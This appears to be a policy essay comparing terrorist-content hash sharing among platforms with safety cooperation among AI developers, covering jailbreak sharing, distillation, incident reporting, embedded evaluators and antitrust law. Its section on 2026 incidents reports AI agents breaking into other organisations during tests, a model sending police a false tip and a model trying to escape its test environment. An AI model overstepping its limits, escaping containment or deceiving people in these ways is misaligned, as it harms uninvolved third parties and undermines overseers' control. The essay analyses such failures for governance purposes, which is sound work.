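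Detecting either effect by counting attacks would take a very long time. From October 2019 to the end of 2024, GIFCT activated hash sharing for ten attacks. If such attacks happened randomly at a constant rate, the number in a similar period would typically vary by about √10, or three. Even if removing videos prevented a quarter of attacks, the expected number would fall only from 10 to 7.5, which researchers could not reliably distinguish from chance. Comparing these years with 2026 would be no better, because GIFCT had widened its criteria by then.

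The link between watching propaganda and committing violence is also indirect. The Atlantic Council cites academic research in which exposure to propaganda that justified violence closely predicted whether people adopted extreme beliefs. But the Council notes that radicalisation does not by itself lead to violence, and that people often need encouragement from someone else before they act. Some of the association may exist because people who already hold extreme views are more likely to look for propaganda.

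Removing most copies of an attack video probably does least to stop people determined to find it. Someone who wants to study the Christchurch attack can search small sites until he finds the video, and the Buffalo attacker copied large parts of the Christchurch manifesto three years after it first appeared. Removing the video from ordinary social media feeds helps a survivor or a child who does not want to see it much more, even if a copy remains on a site they will never visit.

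## What safety information do competing AI developers share?

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that started in July 2023. Much of this information concerns weaknesses in their own products, whereas GIFCT's members mainly share information about videos that other people made. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, co-wrote the 2021 recommendations on GIFCT's taxonomy.

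### What the Forum's members tell one another

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks specific to the most advanced models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, company experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections. Meanwhile, the Forum tried simpler briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum notified researchers at the other companies. It also notified them of OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models.

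The agreement covers three kinds of information:

| Category | Examples the Forum gives |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to fool a model, tampering with training data |
| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate a model, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously |

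Suppose a tester at Anthropic finds a wording that gets Claude to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Anthropic sends the wording to the other members. Google tries it on its own model, Gemini, and, if it works there too, trains Gemini to refuse. Each company has to test a shared jailbreak on its own system before it can make use of it, which isn't necessary with a shared hash.

Google could also use the wording to test its safeguards or plan for an emergency, but not to make general improvements to Gemini. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. These limits matter because a report about what a rival's model can do might also reveal how the rival built it.

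Only members can take part so far. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The full agreement is not public. A 2025 comment on an online forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how anyone would enforce it.

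In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions on subjects such as biology whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. In May the Forum said the exchange had led to improvements at member companies.

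These reports don't include the number of items shared, how much each company contributed or any example of an attack that the sharing prevented. The exchange is plausibly useful, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but the only public evidence comes from the organisation that runs it.

### Sharing evidence of model copying

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about users who had broken their terms of service and ways of detecting attempts to copy their models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in an online article titled *Frontier Model Forum*. The Forum's list of its information-sharing announcements, *FMF Information Sharing*, has no separate entry for this exchange.

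The companies were worried about distillation, in which a developer asks a powerful model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but a competitor can do it secretly through ordinary customer accounts. If the competitor spreads its questions over accounts at several AI companies, each company sees only part of the pattern, so they have a practical reason to share what they find.

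Chris Meserole told a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the student model acquires the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If somebody then releases the student openly, anyone can misuse it. That is a safety concern, but copying also threatens the companies' income. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* says a copy might reach 80 to 90 percent of the original's performance with far less computing power. The companies would have good commercial reasons to share this information even if copying posed no danger to the public.

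Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows competitors to tell one another, particularly about distillation. His request suggests that legal uncertainty was still limiting the exchange more than a year after the members signed.

### AI developers in GIFCT

Five of the Forum's six members also belong to GIFCT: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, since 2025, Anthropic. Of these five, only Anthropic has no large platform for sharing videos, files or messages. OpenAI did not join in 2025, and it is unclear whether any of the companies that have joined since are AI developers.

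GIFCT has published little about what Anthropic does as a member. It did not list Anthropic as a user of the hash-sharing database at the end of 2025, so the company may benefit more from GIFCT's research. In 2025 GIFCT launched Compass, an online portal that gives members intelligence bulletins, guidebooks and background on past attacks and attackers. A company that runs a chatbot could use this material to recognise, for example, that a user asking for help with an essay is quoting an attacker's manifesto. GIFCT's academic network also briefed members on AI at their forum in November 2026.

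One of GIFCT's three working groups in 2025 was called "Artificial Intelligence: Threats and Opportunities". The three groups together had 178 participants from 40 countries. GIFCT says their work helped advance AI safety, but its summary of the year includes no recommendations from the AI group.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Like the Christchurch livestream, the failure began at one company and soon involved its competitors.

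The table combines the companies' disclosures with press reports, including *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* (The Straits Times) and *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* (Asianet Newsable). The October cases come from *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
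|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped them and made the attack public on 16 July |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests | Reuters reported a fourth case in September |
| By September | Meta and Google disclosed that their AI had hacked other organisations | On 21 September the EU and 20 countries called for international oversight |
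| September | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had tried to get into US government websites, among other incidents | OpenAI paused training of its latest models |
| October | Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete US visa applications and that a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip | The State Department processed none of the applications, and the police criticised the delay in telling them |

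OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This number is less alarming than it sounds, because companies may run hundreds of thousands of tests. A model that misbehaved in 2 percent of 500,000 runs would produce 10,000 incidents. Many of these tests also try to provoke bad behaviour. In one such test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, but Anthropic had designed the task to be impossible without escaping. The break-ins are more serious because they affected real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

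Anthropic found its first three cases in a review it began because of the Hugging Face incident. A competitor's failure therefore helped Anthropic discover its own, but news of that failure was already public. Nothing published shows that OpenAI warned the others through the Forum. The agreement would probably have allowed a warning, since it covers models' ability to act autonomously, but it is voluntary. The channel is also private, so the companies may have exchanged details there without saying so.

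Laws on incident reporting did not provide the missing information. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a study by the AI governance think tank GovAI, the public learned of the incidents from AI companies, the companies they had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation.

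California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What companies did on their own

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and announced a wider pause in September. It also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, a weekly newsletter on AI, attributed this to alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably do what its developer intended. OpenAI still released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and by late November, weeks after Astra's planned release, it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*).

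Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

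Anthropic also plans to test a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on future models. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait is shorter, presumably because a company that waited three months would fall behind competitors that didn't.

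Unlike sharing a jailbreak, delaying a model gives a company's rivals time to catch up or move ahead. But each company chose its own delay and can end it at any time. No other developer seems to have matched Anthropic's six weeks, though by early December Amodei's announcement was only a few days old.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he expects good practices to spread without an agreement. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and acknowledges that it works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

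Amodei's argument is most convincing for practices that help with recruitment and cost little. A long delay might also impress job candidates, but it reduces sales. He seems to recognise this limit, because he argues that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its voluntary commitments, and he has asked Congress for binding rules. Some critics want more. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Congressman Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

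### Matching promises on outside evaluators

Competition led two developers to make matching pledges. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. The companies then set up separate programmes with different terms.

The table draws on press reports and two company announcements, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, the only organisation in both programmes, is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

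| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty in more limited roles | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Each assessor gets what OpenAI considers necessary for its task, such as unreleased models, source code or training data |
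| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
| Publication | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information | Assessors publish reports, subject to disclosure periods |

METR got its terms at Anthropic after some resistance. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a later Reuters report carried by CNA, says Anthropic became more open during the talks. METR can now object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk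 report, still needs permission to publish.

OpenAI's programme disappointed several researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff helps evaluators find problems they would not have thought to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

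Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a later and weaker commitment, the White House accord of 29 September, without mentioning the pledge. He is right that the published terms do not give the assessors employee-like access.

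Both companies choose their own evaluators, which limits the evaluators' independence. The programmes also send information to outsiders rather than to competitors, so OpenAI will learn about a failure at Anthropic only if METR or Anthropic publishes it. But METR works inside both companies, so it can at least ask them the same questions.

Legislators may make the pledges mandatory. In November, California announced proposals for independent monitors inside AI companies and for emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Amodei's plan for a federal law also includes embedded evaluators.

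### What the companies have done jointly

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories. The companies promised to strengthen internal controls and admit independent evaluators or auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. All the companies that signed except Nvidia and xAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Two other Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign.

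Mowshowitz thought the accord gave the companies the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. This could matter because competitors that agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. A voluntary accord cannot change that law, but it may make companies less afraid that the government will object. By early December the signatories did not appear to have published a common standard.

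An alert system is further along, though it connects companies with the government rather than with one another. In October the White House's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting them. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance and offered reporting channels.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also want to hear about near misses, which create a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one. They could use these reports to warn other developers, but Hoefer does not describe any rule requiring them to.

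Developers and researchers disagree about how companies should report near misses. The Forum argued in May that laws should require reports only of clearly defined, serious incidents, and that companies should share information about lesser ones voluntarily. It warned that too many compulsory reports could make the important ones easier to miss, and that companies might share less with one another if doing so triggered a duty to report. GovAI's researchers want official reporting to cover near misses too, while encouraging companies to report candidly and early.

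The Forum's members would have to write those reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow. But the worry about candour is reasonable because, as Hoefer notes, a frank account of what failed and when engineers knew would help anyone suing the company as well as other developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that this risk is real. However, the Hugging Face attack was serious and still fell below California's reporting threshold, which supports GovAI's case for wider rules.

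A reporting system can't help until a company notices its own incident. Anthropic's model sent the false tip to Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. A shorter notification deadline would have cut that delay by a few days at most.

Neither the Forum nor its members appear to have announced a shared incident database or a deadline for warning one another. The Forum has said it wants to extend its existing exchange to other AI companies, which could bring in xAI, and possibly to governments. At an online meeting of world leaders on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot in which countries and other interested parties would agree on types of incident and share what they learned from them. He compared it to aviation, where airlines learn from one another's accidents and near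 misses.

In November OpenAI proposed a common measure of progress by publishing figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and calling on other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If every company published comparable figures, outsiders could see whether the industry's progress was speeding up, and a company that slowed down could check whether its rivals had too. The scores would be comparable only if the companies used the same text and calculated them the same way.

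In early December eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, issued a joint statement after recent advances in code-breaking. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that they and the US government urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. Competitors can evidently agree on a public warning when they consider a danger urgent. But in this one the companies asked other organisations to change their encryption, and did not limit what they themselves could build or sell.

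## How good a precedent is this for AI developers?

After Christchurch, the platforms agreed on steps they would take themselves and set up an organisation to continue that work, whereas AI developers and other technology companies used their December statement on encryption to agree on what others should do. AI developers could learn from the platforms' approach if what worked for videos also works for models.

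Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of GIFCT and cooperation between AI developers. Douek came near it in 2020 when she predicted that the platforms' method would spread to other subjects, but she was thinking of content such as deepfakes. People who write about cooperation between AI developers usually compare it with cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls the exchange of threat intelligence more mature in that field, and an article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, suggests copying the legal protection that Congress gave to such exchanges in cybersecurity. The case for or against GIFCT as a precedent therefore has to come from the records of the schemes.

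### Three rival precedents

Companies were matching hashes of child sexual abuse images before they matched hashes of terrorist videos, and GIFCT's founders borrowed the method. Charities and clearinghouses, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, keep lists of hashes that companies can check uploads against. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, and US companies must report any they find, although federal law does not require them to search. Because the law is this clear, companies have little to argue about. A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release has no such certainty, so terrorist content, whose definition is disputed, is the closer precedent.

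Lantern is a programme of the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation. Since 2023, companies in Lantern have shared hashes and also told one another about suspicious accounts, web addresses and search terms. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* records 983,602 of these "signals" for the year and 31 companies enrolled by year-end, three of them financial institutions. In one case, Meta shared signals about a network that was producing and distributing abuse material. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, then found 18 accounts connected to suspected purchases or sales.

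Participation was uneven, as it is in GIFCT. Only 15 of the 31 companies contributed signals in 2025, though 21 reported what they had done with other companies' signals. Those reports give Lantern a published count of results, which GIFCT lacks. Signals contributed to action against at least 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content that year, in addition to anything the company that sent the signal had already done. Although the reporting is voluntary and the count does not show what would have happened without Lantern, GIFCT could collect the same kinds of figures.

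The third rival precedent is cybersecurity. Since the late 1990s, banking, electricity and other industries have set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. If criminals attack one bank with new malware, it can send the others the malware's hash, the network addresses the attackers used and advice on blocking them. A bank that does this may reveal that its own defences failed, so its position is more like that of an AI developer reporting a jailbreak than that of a platform hashing a user's video.

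| Scheme | What members share | Main cost to members | Legal duty | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | Hashes of terrorist content, some web addresses | Staff time, engineering and, since 2025, dues | Removal orders in the EU, but no duty to share hashes | Very little |
| Child abuse image hashes | Hashes of known images and videos | Engineering and human review | US companies must report what they find | Very little |
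| Lantern | Account details, web addresses, hashes, keywords and AI prompts | Investigators' time, vetting and yearly compliance checks | The same reporting duty, with sharing voluntary | Something about a company's users |
| Cybersecurity centres | Signs of an attack, software flaws, defences | Analysts' time and, often, fees | Some duties to report breaches to authorities, with sharing between companies largely voluntary | Where a company's defences failed |
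| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | Researchers' and lawyers' time | Some duties to report incidents to authorities, with sharing between developers voluntary | What a model can do and where it is weak |

GIFCT is the best of these precedents for showing how direct rivals that had all failed in public agreed on an emergency procedure and built an organisation to run it. Lantern is a more useful precedent for sharing information about dangerous users and counting the results, and cybersecurity is more useful for sharing information about one's own weaknesses. The claim that GIFCT is the closest software precedent for *costly* joint safety practice overstates the cost. Members of these schemes spend staff time and some money, but none of the schemes requires them to hold back a product or give up an important source of income.

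### What could take the place of a hash?

Four kinds of AI safety information could serve a similar purpose. They differ in how much they reveal and how easily another developer could use them.

| What a developer might share | Can it do so without exposing secrets? | Could another developer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature of a known misuse attempt | Mostly, if it comes from an account the developer has already banned | Yes, to spot the same attempt again, but poorly if someone rewrites the prompt |
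| Banned-account signal | Yes as regards the model, but it contains personal data | Yes, immediately, as a reason to investigate |
| Incident report | Yes, if it covers only the cause and how to check for it | Yes, after some work by engineers |
| Test result | Often not before release | Only if both companies ran the same test in the same way |

#### Signatures of misuse

For AI developers, the nearest equivalent to a hash of terrorist content is a hash of a prompt, the text a user types into an AI system. Even a similarity hash, like the one GIFCT's members use for PDFs, would often fail, because anyone can ask a chatbot to reword a whole prompt in seconds. Companies could instead compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and are similar for paraphrases. But the companies would have to compute them with the same program, and an embedding can reveal more of the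 original text than a hash does.

Hashing a jailbreak would also hide its wording, which other developers need to test their own models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum therefore have good reason to share jailbreaks in full.

Hashed prompts are better suited to finding a single customer hiding behind many accounts. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed sharing them to combat distillation, along with account details, network origins and patterns of behaviour, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Suppose a company that wants to copy American models puts the same 300,000 questions to each of three developers, using 1,000 accounts at each. Every account asks only 300 questions, which looks normal. One developer notices, bans the accounts and shares hashes of the questions. Another developer then finds 1,000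 accounts whose questions almost all match. An innocent student might match on one or two common questions about photosynthesis, but would not match on 290 out of 300.

Such hashes don't fully hide short prompts, because someone who holds a hash can compute hashes of millions of likely questions until one matches. Developers would therefore do well to share only prompts from accounts they have already banned, so that a mistake does not expose an ordinary customer's questions. Lantern's members already share prompts, although the Tech Coalition's count of 32,729 items in 2025 combines them with keywords. The Coalition also planned a group in 2026 for participants that offer AI services.

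#### Banned accounts

If Anthropic bans someone who repeatedly asks for help making a nerve agent, OpenAI would want to know whether it has the same customer. An email address or payment card number is easy to match exactly, and it reveals nothing about how Claude works. But it does identify a person. When the platforms announced their database in 2016, they promised not to share such information, and much of the scheme's appeal came from that promise.

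Lantern's conditions are a reasonable starting point. A signal must be lawful to share, consistent with the company's published privacy policy, and necessary and proportionate. A company that receives a signal must investigate it independently and may act only if it finds a violation of its own rules. Lantern does not support automated enforcement. These conditions would matter even more for AI, because legitimate research can look alarming. Without them, a virologist banned by one company by mistake could lose access to every leading model on the same day.

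#### Incident reports

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show that a useful warning can contain little information. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic could have told its competitors that a supposedly sealed environment was online, and how to check their own partners for the same fault, without mentioning the model's abilities or training.

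A fuller report, with a record of what the model did at each step, would teach other engineers more. It would also let rivals judge how capable an unreleased model was, and give anyone suing the company useful evidence. Sending a short warning quickly, then a fuller report to a trusted body, would avoid some of this conflict. A person would still have to read either one and work out whether it applies, whereas software can act on a hash by itself.

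#### Test results

Suppose a developer tells its rivals that its next model solved 80 percent of a set of hard virology problems. The rivals learn roughly how far ahead it is, but not how to make their own models safer. Sharing the test itself would be more useful. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in a 2025 pilot, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing can expose blind spots specific to one company. But tests cannot circulate freely, because if the questions end up in a model's training data, its score is no longer valid.

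### What AI developers could take from the platforms

The Christchurch video embarrassed several companies at once, and the Hugging Face attack seems to have had a similar effect. By mid-September, OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to remarks by its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, that The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* relays from Bloomberg. A sceptic would say that such moments pass. The platforms announced an independent GIFCT and a crisis protocol about six months after Christchurch. Within five months of the Hugging Face attack, AI developers had begun talks, separately admitted evaluators and signed a general accord, but had announced no joint emergency procedure.

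AI developers also depend on one another, much as platforms do when a video on one site can spread to the others. If several American companies have comparable models, a foreign competitor needs access to only one of them to distil a rival model. As Just Security's article points out, a company that restricts access to its own model achieves little if the others do not restrict theirs. That gives developers a practical reason to cooperate even if their reputations recover.

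AI developers are better organised than the platforms were in March 2019, because the Frontier Model Forum already has staff and a signed agreement. But its exchange is open only to its six members, which leaves out SpaceXAI, the smaller start-ups and Hugging Face, the victim in July. GIFCT grew from only four founders, though its experience with TikTok and Telegram suggests that important companies may stay out for years. A wider body may be set up separately, since ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, mentions plans for an AI version of the cybersecurity centres that would also cover critical infrastructure. Neither body would be strictly neutral if the largest developers funded and governed it, as the founders do at GIFCT.

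The platforms also began with a scope narrow enough for everyone to accept. Like GIFCT's original rule, the Forum's agreement is narrow, covering only national security and public safety risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). GIFCT's narrow scope left out most far-right material until after an attack. An AI exchange that concentrated on weapons and Chinese copying could similarly overlook agents that cause damage by accident. The Forum's agreement already includes models' ability to act autonomously, so its members would need to use that provision rather than write a new one.

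GIFCT was easy to join because each member could decide what to do about a match, and the same rule would suit AI developers. Anthropic could warn Google about a jailbreak, and Google would decide how Gemini responds. But Google could ignore the warning without anyone outside the company knowing. Google had GIFCT's hashes for years and did not apply them everywhere it could, which became public only because an Australian regulator asked. AI developers could reduce this problem by adopting Lantern's practice of reporting what recipients did with each signal.

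The crisis protocol is probably the most useful thing to copy. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and on 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. Under a protocol agreed in advance, Hugging Face could have sent every developer the times of the attack and the network addresses involved, and asked each to check its logs. That might have identified the source several days sooner. It would not have prevented the attack, which was over by 13 July, but finding the source sooner would have mattered a great deal if the agents had still been running.

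Such a protocol could adapt GIFCT's written conditions and apply when an AI system has acted outside the limits its operator set, has affected somebody outside the company, and may have done so because of a fault that other developers' systems share. At GIFCT, a board of company representatives approves activation. That works when the attacker has no connection to the companies, but an AI developer should not be able to vote on whether its own accident counts as an emergency. A duty officer on the organisation's staff could decide instead. The companies would also need to rehearse, as GIFCT's members did with Europol a month before the Halle attack.

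### Where the comparison breaks down

Many attempts to misuse AI repeat something a developer has already seen, but the worst failures may be new. No list of known prompts would have flagged the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Cooperation can still help with new failures, because different accidents often have the same cause. For example, an environment that wrongly allows internet access can lead to a break-in at one company and a false police report at another, and a developer that fixes it prevents both. GIFCT's protocol also covers new events, because members can alert each other before anyone has a hash. But this only helps with accidents that people notice, not with a model that behaves well in every test and badly later.

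#### The cost of waiting

The difference in cost is a harder objection to answer. If a new model would bring in $100 million a week, delaying it by 60 days would cost its developer about $860 million in sales, more than 250 times what GIFCT spent in 2025. Some customers would also sign up with a competitor and stay there.

If every leading developer waited, customers could not switch to a rival that had gone ahead, and much of the income would be delayed rather than lost. A joint delay would therefore cost each company far less than delaying alone. In an essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected that it would slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

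GIFCT offers little guidance on the last part of that offer. A platform that joins the database and then neglects it harms its users and the common effort but gains no lead over YouTube, whereas a developer that agreed to stop training and secretly continued might gain a decisive lead. To detect this, somebody would have to check computing records, training runs and internal use of models. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and might be able to do some of this, although the published terms do not assign it that task and the terms at OpenAI are narrower. Arms control and financial auditing offer more useful experience of verification than content moderation does.

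#### Disagreement about the harm

After Christchurch, companies, governments and most of the public wanted the video removed. AI developers have no comparable agreement. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers will not buy dangerous products. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has called the talk of an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, regards it as an attempt by established firms to shape the rules in their favour.

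The platforms disagreed about terrorism in general, so they began with groups on a UN list. Their history suggests that developers who disagree about whether AI could escape human control can still agree that a chatbot should not explain how to grow a dangerous virus. That agreement is enough for sharing jailbreaks and details of banned accounts. But a slowdown would require companies to agree on how close the danger is and how long a delay is justified, and a short list of things everyone condemns does not settle either question.

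### What competition law allows

The last objection concerns US competition (antitrust) law, which affects cooperation that requires little of developers very differently from cooperation that requires a lot. The main statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others under a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

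Safety counts for little when courts judge agreements between competitors under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy" of the law, a phrase quoted in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can make claims that others can check. The report also notes that competitors can still work together lawfully if they take proper precautions.

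#### Sharing information

In 2014, companies were afraid to tell one another about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce that law, responded that it should not block legitimate sharing. Their statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack, but not prices, output or business plans. In 2015 Congress passed an exemption that also protected companies from private lawsuits and state law.

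AI developers have no equivalent, and some of their lawyers are cautious. Meserole testified that members of the Frontier Model Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's article, which quotes him, calls antitrust fears a central factor holding developers back. It adds that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, leaving companies with less guidance. People who helped develop the proposal for an exemption wrote the article, and companies may find it more convenient to blame the law than their own rivalry. But a cautious lawyer can still stop a researcher from contacting a competitor, even if a court would allow it.

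Officials have been sceptical about the need for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a lawyers' commentary, collects their statements from September 2026. Stanley Woodward, then in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited AI developers to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine work on safety and security needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was more hostile, giving his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. OpenAI's Lehane also thought his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver.

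The sceptics are probably right about anything resembling a hash. Jailbreaks, signs of an attack and short incident warnings are close to what the 2014 statement allowed companies to share. New guidance would still help by giving company lawyers something to rely on. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and in February 2026 the two agencies began asking for comments on cooperation between competitors.

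GIFCT's design also fits the precautions that Mondaq's commentary recommends: a narrow purpose, limits on commercially sensitive information and independent decisions by each company. Independent decisions are especially important for banned accounts. An agreement among developers not to serve a particular customer could be an illegal boycott, but a company that receives a warning and decides for itself faces less legal risk. The commentary also recommends considering the effects on companies that are left out. If a start-up cannot learn about a jailbreak until months after its larger competitors, its product is both weaker and less safe.

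#### Agreeing to wait

Joint delays are much riskier. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the US law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could regard them as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. As in the earlier example, developers can delay together without losing customers because no competitor offers a newer model, and antitrust law exists to preserve customers' ability to switch. Even a modest delay could raise this problem. The US government has asked for 30 days to examine new models before release. If three developers each privately wanted to offer 90 days but feared losing ground, they could not safely agree to do it together.

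A lawsuit filed in the third quarter of 2026 already alleges that leading AI developers coordinated to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Private plaintiffs can bring such cases whatever the Justice Department thinks.

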